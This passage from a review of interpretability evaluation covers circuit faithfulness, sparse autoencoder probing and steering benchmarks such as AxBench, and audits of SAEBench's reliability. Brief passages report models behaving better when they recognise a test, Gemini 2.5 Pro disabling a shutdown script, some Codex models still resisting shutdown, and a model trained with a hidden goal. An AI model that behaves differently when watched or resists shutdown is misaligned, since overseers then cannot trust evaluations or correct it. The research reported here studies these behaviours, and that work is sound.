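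The three-edge circuit may solve the task in a way that tells us little about how the whole model normally does it. The circuit runs from the input through the first MLP layer and one attention head to the output. That head appears to be one of the negative name movers, which lower the right answer's score in the intact model. With everything else set to zero, the circuit may succeed by suppressing whichever name appears twice.

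Stricter requirements seem to leave fewer possible circuits. With another discovery method, circuits from different random seeds overlapped by as little as 6% when they only had to choose the right name, but by at least 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative groups of neurons are common when the model is uncertain of its answer and rarer when it is confident.

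Circuits with different edges aren't necessarily rival explanations. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for copying text from five Pythia models, using words of different frequencies. The circuits looked specialised, but edges found with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. To check that their tests could detect real differences, they trained small transformers to use different components for two rules, and the tests detected the difference.

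In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two analysts using reasonable settings would draw the same conclusion about where GPT-2 performs the indirect-object task. He fixed his analysis in advance and tried 15,840 combinations of published settings, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. Of these, 48% placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44% in late ones. 73% of pairs of these analyses disagreed about the circuit's location or approximate size. When all analyses used the same evaluation metric, 59% of pairs disagreed.

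These percentages probably overstate the disagreement among circuits that researchers would publish, because a third of the circuits in the study had only ten edges, and the smallest ones chose the right name only about half the time. When Mahale compared only the locations of equal-sized circuits, 27% of pairs disagreed, against 38% for random circuits. The discovered circuits therefore provide some information about location, but not enough to support a confident claim about a layer. The study covers only one model and one task.

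### Fixing the ablation and the question in advance

Defenders of faithfulness can reasonably reply that much of this instability comes from comparing answers to different questions. Someone who wants to know how GPT-2 chooses between two names, given that a name comes next, should ablate with averages from similar prompts. Someone who also wants to know how it decides to produce a name should ablate with zeros. Once researchers have fixed the question, prompts, ablation and metric, a score of 0.875 has a definite meaning, and a score of 0.40 from another procedure does not contradict it. Fixing them before seeing results also prevents researchers from gaming the score by choosing whichever ablation gives the best one.

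All three algorithms succeeded on the compiled program, which supports this defence. Mahale's results don't refute it, because he standardised one choice at a time, whereas the defence requires fixing all of them. But the twenty searches by Chen and colleagues all used the same task, ablation and objective, and still found circuits with few edges in common. Under fixed conditions, then, faithfulness is a valid measure of whether a circuit is *sufficient* for the behaviour, but not of whether it is the only sufficient circuit or whether the intact model depends on it.

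Removing the circuit provides some of the missing evidence. *Slaying the Hydra* proposes a score called "kill", which is 1 when ablating the circuit does as much damage as ablating every candidate component. This score can differ greatly from faithfulness. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), 14 of 16 circuits with 20 neurons recovered at least 95% of the model's probability for the right word, but removing the circuit cut that probability to a fifth or less in only 11 cases. The model evidently had another way to reach the same answer for some words.

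A removal test is more informative when it compares the circuit with plausible alternatives. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for circuits that distinguish living from non-living things. In each model, ablating the 20 highest-ranked edges did more damage than ablating any of 100 other sets of 20 drawn from the next 180 edges in the ranking. This is good evidence that the models depend on those edges in particular, although the comparison can't rule out an important set that the ranking method missed.

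## Performance on practical tasks, compared with simple methods

Another way to judge an interpretability method is to test whether it helps with a task outside interpretability. If an SAE has found the concepts that a model uses, someone with the SAE should be able to detect or control those concepts better than someone without it. The comparison has to include simple methods that don't claim to explain anything, because a good result could come from the model or the data rather than the explanation.

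*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) argues that SAEs that advance understanding should help on "a real, hard-to-fake model control or explainability task". In a position paper, Barez, Haklay and colleagues argue more generally that interpretability mainly lacks evaluation criteria, not methods, and that people should judge it by whether its insights lead to concrete decisions and interventions outside the field.

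Success on practical tasks is stronger evidence about a method than failure is. A method that found nothing real would be unlikely to beat good baselines repeatedly. But a method can lose because it found nothing, because the task didn't need what it found, or because the researchers used it badly. Much of the dispute over SAEs is about which of these explains their losses to baselines.

### SAE probes on 113 datasets

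Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. To build an SAE probe, they ran each text through Gemma-2-9B and encoded the activations at the last token with an SAE. They picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on those alone. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained directly on the activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

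Someone who tries enough SAE probes will eventually find one that does best on the test set by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who picks the method that does best on validation data and then uses it on the test data. They measured whether adding SAE probes to the options raised the practitioner's average test AUC. With up to 1,024 training examples per dataset, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average AUC fell slightly.

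A simple classifier with plenty of data leaves little room for improvement, so they also tried four harder conditions:

- *Scarce data*: as few as two training examples.
- *Unbalanced classes*: one class made up anywhere from 5% to 95% of the examples.
- *Wrong labels*: they flipped up to half of the training labels at random.
- *Shifted data*: the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance by being in another language.

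SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any level of data scarcity, class imbalance or label noise. On the eight datasets with distribution shift, they often did worse than logistic regression. The result for scarce data is perhaps the most damaging, because a true list of features should help most there. Choosing a few latents from a list of 16,000 should take fewer examples than fitting a weight for each of Gemma's 3,584 activation dimensions.

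One failure on the shifted datasets involved a latent that detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the texts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent wasn't active on the French phrase at all. The practical test revealed a fault that wasn't apparent from the latent's machine-written description, "mentions of living rooms".

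The results also depended heavily on the choice of baseline. Bricken and colleagues had earlier reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. In the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each latent's highest value anywhere in the text raised this to 19.6%, but the baselines still used only the last token. When the researchers added a baseline that learned which tokens to attend to, the figure dropped to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent wins had come from giving the SAE probes more of the text.

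They also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant, which is further evidence that reconstruction was a weak guide to usefulness.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team expected sparse SAE probes to generalise better to unfamiliar data because they were interpretable, but this turned out to be mostly false, according to its December 2025 essay *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team also saw poor results on unlearning (removing knowledge from a model) and decided to give SAE research a lower priority. It still considered SAEs somewhat useful, but not enough to justify the field's level of investment. The essay mentions one partial exception, a study in which SAEs seemed better for detecting personal information, though not when the data was only in English.

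### AxBench

Steering is a more direct test of whether a latent matters to the model, because the latent has to change what the model writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs on both detection and steering. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The concepts were Neuronpedia's descriptions of SAE latents, so each came with a latent that was supposed to represent it.

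The other methods learned each concept from 144 short examples. GPT-4o-mini wrote the half that contained the concept, and the Gemma model wrote the rest. The simplest method, difference in means, computes

w = (average h with the concept) − (average h without it)

and steers by adding a multiple of w to the activations. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction to detect the concept and steer towards it. LoRA fine-tunes the model through a small set of added weights. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept.

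The steering score is the same harmonic mean of three grades, from 0 to 2, as in the study of 90 SAEs. Averaged over the four layers, the results were:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, original latent | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen from examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
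| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The classifier in the "word counts" row ignored the model and counted the words in the text, yet it detected concepts far better than the original SAE latents did. This is partly because language models wrote the examples, and Wu and colleagues say that word counts exploit the statistical biases of such text. The evaluation included some difficult negatives, which used related words in a different sense, but word counts still scored 0.914, so it is not a demanding test of understanding.

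Many of the SAE's detection errors seem to come from the descriptions of its latents. When Wu and colleagues chose a latent using the training examples instead of Neuronpedia's label, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. So the SAE often had a latent that detected the concept well, but it wasn't the one whose description named the concept. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their results partly reflect the limits of automatic descriptions.

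Better detection did not lead to better steering, though. The latents chosen from examples steered slightly worse than the original ones, and the linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering.

### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

If the original latents were a poor choice for steering, SAEs might do better with a different selection method. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which respond to particular words, from output features, which make the model write particular words. One latent was strongly active on the word "primary". Amplifying it a little did nothing, and amplifying it a lot made the model repeat "school". Another latent promoted the word "hair", and amplifying it made the model write fluent sentences about hair.

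To find output features, Arad and colleagues first identify 20 tokens that a latent's direction favours when they pass it straight to the model's output layer. They then amplify the latent while the model continues a neutral phrase, "In my experience,". For the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens, they compute

P = (1 − r / V) × p

where r is the token's rank among all possible next tokens, V is the number of possible tokens and p is the token's probability. The output score is the increase in P caused by amplifying the latent. Few latents had both a high output score and a high score for responding to the same words in the input. This fits the weak link between autointerp scores and steering in the study of 90 SAEs.

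Arad and colleagues then repeated the SAE part of AxBench on Gemma-2-9B, discarding latents with low output scores:

| SAE steering score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Repeated by Arad and colleagues, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement from selecting better latents, but the middle row shows that some of the gain appeared before any selection. At layer 31, repeating the experiment accounted for 0.247 of the 0.330 increase, or about three quarters. At layer 20, it accounted for less than a third. They suggest that the repeated experiment may have given different results because it used a different sample of instructions or because the language model that graded the answers was unstable.

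A change of 0.247 with no intended change of method is a serious noise problem. In the original results, the difference in means beat the SAE by only 0.018 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues did not rerun the other methods, so their new SAE scores are not directly comparable with the old baseline scores.

The filter also changes which concepts count towards the average, because it discards each latent together with its concept, while the baseline scores still cover every concept. In a separate sample of latents from all layers, even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of them. The result therefore supports the claim that *some* SAE latents steer well and that a test that takes little compute can find them, but it doesn't show that an SAE can steer towards a concept chosen beforehand.

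Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, changed the labels as well. They used posts from Stack Exchange, question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched each tag to latents that were active on posts with that tag, removed latents with low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches. On the AxBench test, these latents steered almost as well as LoRA but not as well as prompting. They developed the method on one layer and tested it on another, which makes it less likely that they had tuned it to one set of results.

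Their method uses labelled data, so it gives up one advantage of SAEs, which can be trained without labels. Someone who already has labelled examples of baseball posts could instead use them to compute a difference in means or to fine-tune the model. Keeping only the 50 best matches also makes the test easier. Still, their results and those of Arad and colleagues make it hard to read AxBench as evidence that SAE directions are useless for control, because AxBench tested SAEs with a particular set of descriptions, and those descriptions caused much of the poor performance.

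Selecting latents remains difficult. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested several ways of ranking latents, steering with the top few and then adding more. Steering did not improve consistently under any ranking as latents were added, and beyond some point the extra latents had little effect or made it worse.

Prompting beat SAEs in all of these comparisons. Jørgensen and Hansen call this baseline somewhat unfair because developers train the models to follow instructions. That is a good reason not to treat the gap as a measure of how much SAEs reveal, but prompting still works better for someone who just wants the model to write about baseball.

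### Finding things nobody was looking for

Probing and steering tests begin with a concept that somebody has already named, which favours methods that learn from labelled examples. An SAE might be more useful to someone who doesn't know what to look for. Google DeepMind takes roughly this view. It considers SAEs a powerful tool for discovery, but thinks a researcher who already has a concept to study is better off building a dataset for it. Its examples of discovery include the finding that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and the recovery of a goal that researchers had hidden in a model.

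Kantamneni and colleagues made two such discoveries themselves. In one dataset, the task was to tell whether a text was written by a person or by ChatGPT, and a latent that responded mainly to punctuation achieved an AUC of 0.82. This led them to notice a flaw in the data that explained the high score. The ChatGPT texts usually ended with a full stop, while the human ones often ended with a space.

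The other discovery concerned CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent appeared to detect ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences it classified differently from CoLA looked ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote differed from CoLA's label on 25% of them. On those sentences, the latent matched the vote considerably more often than logistic regression did. But the two methods were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the latent must have done worse on the rest.

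The ordinary CoLA score could not have shown the latent's advantage, because a correct answer on a mislabelled sentence counts as an error. The language models may also be wrong about some sentences, since human judges in an earlier study disagreed with only 13% of the labels.

In both cases, Kantamneni and colleagues later found they could have made the discovery with logistic regression. They treat this as evidence that the SAE had no special advantage. The comparison is a little unfair to the SAE, because they already knew what to look for. A better test would be to give the same datasets to two groups of researchers, only one of which has an SAE, and count the flaws each group finds.

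SAEs have also helped with some specific tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues list earlier studies in which SAEs helped remove bias from a classifier, find undesirable features in a model of human preferences, and stop a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for searching text). They consider these results promising but note that each study covers a single example and that the baselines vary in quality.

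### Proxy tasks and North Stars

Google DeepMind's essay develops these experiences into a general method. The team spent much of 2024 trying to improve SAEs' reconstruction at a given sparsity. It now thinks it would have learned much faster from practical tasks, because nobody could tell how a lower but still substantial reconstruction error affected what an SAE could do.

The essay recommends that researchers start with a *North Star*, a meaningful step towards making advanced AI go well. They then choose a *proxy task* that they can measure on today's models and that should indicate progress towards the North Star. To check a task, they should ask whether success would make them believe they had made such progress. The essay also recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning, and developing new ones only when these fail.

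The essay's main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. According to Google DeepMind, Anthropic found before release that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had dropped to 0% because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Anthropic researchers then subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. They had obtained the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not provide a better one.

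In this example, the North Star is to stop models from acting differently when someone is testing them, and the proxy task is to suppress that behaviour in a current model. The result was useful to people who had to decide how far to trust the 0%. But the rise to 8% doesn't by itself show that the method worked. The rate of bad behaviour should rise if the model was hiding it and the method removed evaluation awareness, but it would also rise if the intervention simply made the model behave worse. Google DeepMind says that ruling out such side effects is a core difficulty, although it doesn't think they explain this result. One way to check would be to subtract unrelated directions of the same size.

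### Noticing when a task stops tracking its goal

Google DeepMind warns that Goodhart's law applies to proxy tasks. A lie detector that recognises only open admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception entirely. Google DeepMind advises researchers to keep asking how their task could diverge from the goal, to test on different data, and to replace the task if it no longer tracks the goal.

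This advice is sensible but hard to follow. The North Star usually concerns future models, so nobody can measure it and compare it with the proxy task. The essay also doesn't specify who should check whether the two diverge, how often, or how much evidence would justify abandoning a task. People who have spent months on a task are not well placed to make that decision.

One of the essay's own cases shows that a success on one model may not carry over to others. Google DeepMind's researchers studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. They read its reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown came first, it always complied. This test was easy to run and convincingly supported their explanation for Gemini. But the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models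 still resisted occasionally after the same clarification. The Gemini result was therefore an unreliable guide to other models, which became clear only when those models were tested.

This is a reason to treat success on a proxy task as evidence about the models and conditions tested, and to have other researchers try the method on different ones, but it doesn't justify going back to reconstruction error.

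### Usefulness without understanding

A different criticism is that practical tasks push understanding aside. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, yogesh describes two standards for judging interpretability research: whether researchers learned something about how a model works, and whether they improved a chosen metric. yogesh expects the second to take over, because an improved number is easier to recognise as progress. Researchers who study a model's internals would then have to put in extra effort while competing with people who don't study them, and only the work that beats simple baselines would survive.

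yogesh's example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which train a language model to translate activations into text. The text may help someone monitor a model, but Anthropic acknowledges that nobody can tell which part of an activation produced a given statement, and that the translator may describe things the activation doesn't contain. yogesh concludes that the method could fail on both scoreboards. The evidence for failure in practice is thin, since a translator that sometimes produces false descriptions could still catch problems that other monitors miss. A comparison with those monitors could settle whether it does.

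The criticism also doesn't apply to all of Google DeepMind's essay, which allows proxy tasks that are about understanding. A researcher can count a correct prediction as success, even if it has no obvious connection to safety. For instance, if a single direction controls whether a model refuses requests, ablating that direction should make the model answer harmful ones. Sharkey and colleagues would also accept a correct prediction of this kind as evidence.

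Even a task designed to test understanding of a model can be solved by other means. In a study by Marks and colleagues, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who didn't know the goal tried to find it. Google DeepMind praises this as a test of whether people can tell what is going on inside a model, but adds that the investigators had access to a dataset with some obviously suspicious training documents, so some of the successful approaches amounted to a sophisticated text search. Finding the goal this way was still a success for an auditor, but it was weaker evidence that anyone had read the goal from the model's internals.

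yogesh is right that the two scoreboards can disagree. Prompting had the best steering score in AxBench, and that score is a fair guide for someone choosing a way to make Gemma write about a topic. It says nothing about how Gemma represents the topic, because a person can write the prompt without looking inside the model. So the same score can be valid as a measure of usefulness and invalid as a measure of understanding.

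A method can also identify a model's features correctly without outperforming a simple baseline. Suppose a researcher had the complete and correct list of a model's features and wanted to detect one of them. With a thousand labelled examples, logistic regression might find the right direction without the list, so the list would add nothing to the score. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that even the true features might give a probe only a mild advantage, and describe probing performance as "ultimately still a proxy metric". They suggest repeating the comparison on models trained on board games, where researchers could use partial ground truth to measure how much a correct list helps.

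## Testing the sparse autoencoder benchmarks themselves

Kantamneni and colleagues' caveat about probing performance applies to every score used to compare SAEs. SAEBench, which Chanin calls the de facto standard, combines several such proxies. If it gives the wrong SAEs the highest scores, researchers will build on those designs.

### What SAEBench measures

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because they had no single ideal measure of an SAE's quality. Three of its eight measures are the familiar loss recovered, autointerp score and absorption. The other five are:

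- *Sparse probing*: how accurately a few latents detect a known concept, such as a text's language.
- *Unlearning*: whether suppressing a few latents removes dangerous biology knowledge and leaves other knowledge intact.
- *RAVEL*: whether changing latents can alter one fact about a city or person without altering others.
- *Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR)*: whether ablating a few latents stops a biased classifier from relying on an irrelevant trait.
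- *Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP)*: whether ablating the latents for one category harms the detection of that category alone.

SAEBench evaluates more than 200 SAEs and reports each measure separately, because the measures have different scales and amounts of noise, and any weighting would be arbitrary. A combined score would also hide trade-offs, since descriptions of latents tend to be better at low L0, while RAVEL and TPP scores are better at high L0.

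When one metric gives an odd result, having many others doesn't show which to trust. In the first version of SAEBench, from December 2024, ReLU SAEs seemed to have less absorption than other designs. After Karvonen and colleagues improved the training, ReLU SAEs had the most. They think the earlier result came from a large number of latents that never activated. They also found that SAEs trained on a random copy of Pythia-1B got higher TPP scores than SAEs trained on the real model. They warn that this comparison may be unfair, because probes on the random model are less accurate to begin with.

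### Making data with known features

To find out which scores are right, researchers need SAEs whose true quality they can calculate. The synthetic dataset SynthSAEBench makes this possible. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose 16,384 random directions in a 768-dimensional space to serve as features. They arranged 10,880 of them in 128 trees, in which each feature has up to four children. A child can occur only when its parent does, and two children of the same parent never occur together, just as an animal can be a dog or a bird but not both. Weak random correlations also make some features more likely to occur together. An input contains 34 features on average.

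The recommended SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because SAEs trained on language models presumably also have fewer latents than those models have features. This makes the task harder, since an SAE that is too small can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing several features into one latent.

The dataset provides two true scores. GT-MCC measures whether the latents point in the right directions. It pairs each latent with a different feature, choosing the pairs that make the total similarity as high as possible, and takes the average:

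GT-MCC = average of |cosine similarity between a latent's direction and its feature's direction|

GT-F1 measures whether the latents are active on the right inputs. For each latent and its best-matching feature,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a latent is active on 100 inputs, 80 of which contain its feature, and the feature occurs in 160 inputs in total. Its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is about 0.62. GT-F1 is the average F1 over all latents. A latent can have exactly the right direction and still get a low F1 because it activates too readily.

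The best SAEs reached a GT-F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained enough information to do better. Every feature in this dataset is a single direction, so the SAEs' errors can't be explained by features having some other structure. However, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concede that they don't know how many features a real model has or how strongly those features are correlated, so good results on this dataset may not carry over to real models.

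### Five requirements and three tests

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, sets out five requirements for a good proxy. It should:

- rise with true quality, where that is known;
- rise as an SAE trains;
- give nearly the same result when someone repeats the evaluation with a different random seed;
- separate different SAEs by much more than its own fluctuations;
- rank SAEs the same way under settings that are supposed to be interchangeable.

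No single set of SAEs can test all five, so he ran three tests. He repeated each evaluation five times on finished SAEs, scored other SAEs at many points during training, and compared scores with true quality on SynthSAEBench.

The audit covers autointerp, RAVEL, SCR, TPP, sparse probing and sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing. Sae-probes replaces SAEBench's five probing datasets with the 113 that Kantamneni and colleagues collected, and tunes each probe by cross-validation. Chanin left out absorption because it diagnoses one particular fault, and unlearning because it needs chat models.

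He is a co-author of SAEBench and the lead author of SynthSAEBench, so he is testing one benchmark he worked on against another. This is slightly circular, because SynthSAEBench is considered realistic partly because it reproduces patterns from SAEBench, such as the success of Matryoshka SAEs.

### How big a difference has to be

Suppose two SAEs are equally good and a researcher evaluates each once. If repeated evaluations of one SAE have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. With σ known exactly, 95% of such differences would be smaller than 1.96 × √2 × σ, or 2.77σ. Chanin had only an estimate, s, from five runs. He therefore replaced 1.96 with 2.776, the corresponding value from a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

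minimum reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

For autointerp, s was 0.004, which gives 0.016. A score of 0.850 is therefore not reliably better than 0.840, but 0.860 is. On an SAE for Gemma-2-2B with about 65,000 latents, the results were:

| Measure | Average score | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
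| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

For TPP with 50 latents, the difference needed is almost as large as the score. With 10 latents, it is larger than the score, at about 0.039 compared with an average score of 0.025.

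Evaluating each SAE several times and averaging the results reduces the threshold. Chanin's formula gives about 2.27s for three runs and 1.46s for five. His appendix instead gives 1.6s and 1.0s, which don't follow from the formula and would make researchers too confident.

The threshold accounts only for randomness in evaluating a finished SAE. Training the same design with a new seed produces a different SAE, which may score differently. A difference above the threshold is therefore evidence that one SAE scores higher than another, but not that its design is better. The threshold is also set for a single comparison. Between equally good SAEs, about one comparison in twenty will show a difference above it by chance, so someone who tries many variants needs a stricter threshold.

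### How TPP and SCR failed

For TPP, a researcher trains a probe for each of several categories, such as accountants, architects and dentists, on short biographies. She then ablates the N latents that matter most to one probe and computes

TPP = fall in that probe's accuracy − average fall in the other probes' accuracy

If ablating ten "accountant" latents lowers the accountant probe's accuracy from 95% to 75% and the other probes' accuracy from 95% to 93%, the score is 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18. The final score is the average across categories.

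SCR starts with a deliberately biased probe. In its training data, every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so the probe can use gender to tell the jobs apart. The researcher ablates the N latents most associated with gender and tests the probe on data in which gender and job are unrelated:

SCR = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased probe − accuracy before)

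If ablation raises accuracy from 60% to 74% and an unbiased probe reaches 95%, the score is 14/35 = 0.40.

Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each, saving 28 checkpoints. With 50 or more latents ablated, TPP and SCR both fell during training in all four SAEs. With ten ablated, TPP rose in all four, but SCR fell in both BatchTopK SAEs. In one of them, SCR fell by about 0.09 over the period he analysed, more than evaluation noise can explain.

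He says the decline at 500 latents implies that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. That goes too far, because he excluded the untrained checkpoints from the analysis. Requiring scores to rise during training is also a problem, because it assumes that training improves SAEs. The training loss is itself a questionable proxy, and if longer training increased absorption, scores on a good absorption metric should get worse.

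The synthetic test doesn't rely on that assumption. Chanin trained 35 SAEs (five designs at seven levels of L0) and built versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR from the known features. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and true quality, where 1 means the two rankings match and −1 means they are reversed. All the tasks use features common enough that the SAEs have room to represent them.

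| Measure | Latents used | Correlation with GT-MCC | Correlation with GT-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combined features | 16 | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

With 500 latents, better SAEs tended to get lower SCR scores. But Karvonen and colleagues had already warned that their results no longer held at 500, and they used 20 for their main comparisons. At 20 latents, SCR still correlated positively with GT-MCC.

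A more serious failure occurred when ablating ten latents, a setting Chanin treats as standard. He built a perfect SAE from the 4,096 most common true features, and it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This may be because a perfect SAE needs only one or two latents for the unwanted feature, so ablating ten also removes latents that the probe needs. An SAE that spreads the feature over ten latents would lose less. If this explanation is right, SCR penalises SAEs for isolating a concept well, which it is meant to reward.

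TPP with ten latents rose during training but did not correlate with GT-MCC. With 500 latents, it correlated fairly well with GT-MCC but fell during training, so neither setting passes both tests. TPP also correlated better with GT-MCC on rarer features, which the SAEs had too few latents to represent separately. Chanin suspects that TPP responds to how an SAE mixes features.

He also reports that SCR's correlation with GT-MCC ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 across three altered versions of the dataset, and says chance can't explain this variation. That claim is doubtful, because each version had only five trained SAEs. With five, moving one SAE from first place to last lowers a rank correlation from 1 to 0.

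Chanin recommends that researchers avoid TPP and SCR. This weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs, which did best on both, but doesn't overturn it. Matryoshka SAEs also led on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing, and had the best GT-MCC and GT-F1 when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested them.

### Sparse probing and sae-probes did better

Sparse probing tracked true quality most closely. Its correlation with GT-MCC was +0.87 on tasks that combined two or three features, as "contains the letter L" might combine features for the capital and lower-case letter. On tasks that involved detecting rare features the SAEs had no room for, the correlation was usually weak or negative, as it should be.

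Single-feature tasks were less informative because they were too easy. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE scored above 99%, though their GT-MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The low correlation with GT-F1 is also a concern. Chanin counts a score as successful if it tracks either true measure, but in most designs raising L0 tends to lower GT-F1 while leaving GT-MCC steady or raising it. Because the 35 SAEs differ widely in L0, some of the correlation with GT-MCC may arise because both scores tend to increase with L0.

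Sae-probes was the most reliable measure in the audit. Among the four SAEs trained for 1.5 billion tokens, the spread in its scores between SAEs was five to seven times as large as the fluctuations between checkpoints. The ratio was at most 4.2 for the original sparse probing and 1.8 for autointerp. Chanin attributes this reliability to the larger collection of datasets and the tuning of the probes. But the evidence that sae-probes tracks true quality is indirect, because it comes from the synthetic version of sparse probing.

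Mean squared reconstruction error had a ratio of 14, higher than any of the measures of latent quality, so it separates SAEs most clearly. Low noise makes a score easy to hill-climb whether or not it is valid, and Matching Pursuit SAEs can reduce this error without learning the true features.

### Why the measures disagree about similar SAEs

The measures' rankings of the four SAEs with deliberately large differences had an average correlation of +0.44. Chanin also trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in how many smaller nested SAEs each training step included. The average correlation on these was +0.08, even though he had excluded the noisiest measures. The rankings from ordinary sparse probing with one latent and with ten had a correlation of −0.4.

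Noise alone could produce much of this. Suppose two measures both track quality, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. If one SAE is truly better by 0.05, both measures will almost always rank it first. If it is better by only 0.005, each measure ranks the pair correctly about 64% of the time, so the two measures agree about 54% of the time (0.64² + 0.36²), slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

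Most SAE research consists of comparisons like the second one. Researchers adjust a penalty or an activation function, get a slightly higher score, and publish the change for others to build on.

To find out how much of the variation came from the change in design, Chanin trained each Matryoshka variant with three seeds. For sparse probing with one latent, the variant accounted for 5% of the variation in the score and the training seed for 71%. Only seven of 34 scores differed reliably between variants: three measures of reconstruction, the share of latents that ever activate, RAVEL, and sae-probes with one latent and with five. Even for sae-probes with one latent, the variant accounted for only 27% of the variation.

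On nine of the 34 scores, a different variant won with each of the three seeds. Choosing among the four variants at random would produce this result 37.5% of the time, or for about 13 scores, so Chanin is right to treat it as an illustration and not as separate evidence.

Some of the disagreement is systematic. Mean squared error ranked the variant with one smaller nested SAE above the variant with two under all three seeds, while sae-probes with five latents ranked them the other way every time. More seeds won't resolve this disagreement, because the two scores seem to measure different properties. A researcher would have to decide which property matters for their purpose. The averages are also rough, since each comes from rankings of only four SAEs trained on one language model, Gemma-2-2B.

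### What the more reliable scores miss

Sparse probing, sae-probes and autointerp look only at when latents are active, and ignore their directions. Chanin demonstrated this by shuffling the directions in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, so that each latent was active on the same inputs as before but had another latent's direction. He also tested an SAE with random weights and the same L0:

| Measure | Original | Shuffled directions | Random weights |
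|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Autointerp | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

SCR and TPP both fell to about zero when the directions were wrong, although TPP's drop is less certain because its scores are so noisy. Sparse probing and sae-probes, which did best elsewhere in the audit, didn't detect the wrong directions. Someone who used only those two benchmarks could pick an SAE that is useless for steering or editing a model.

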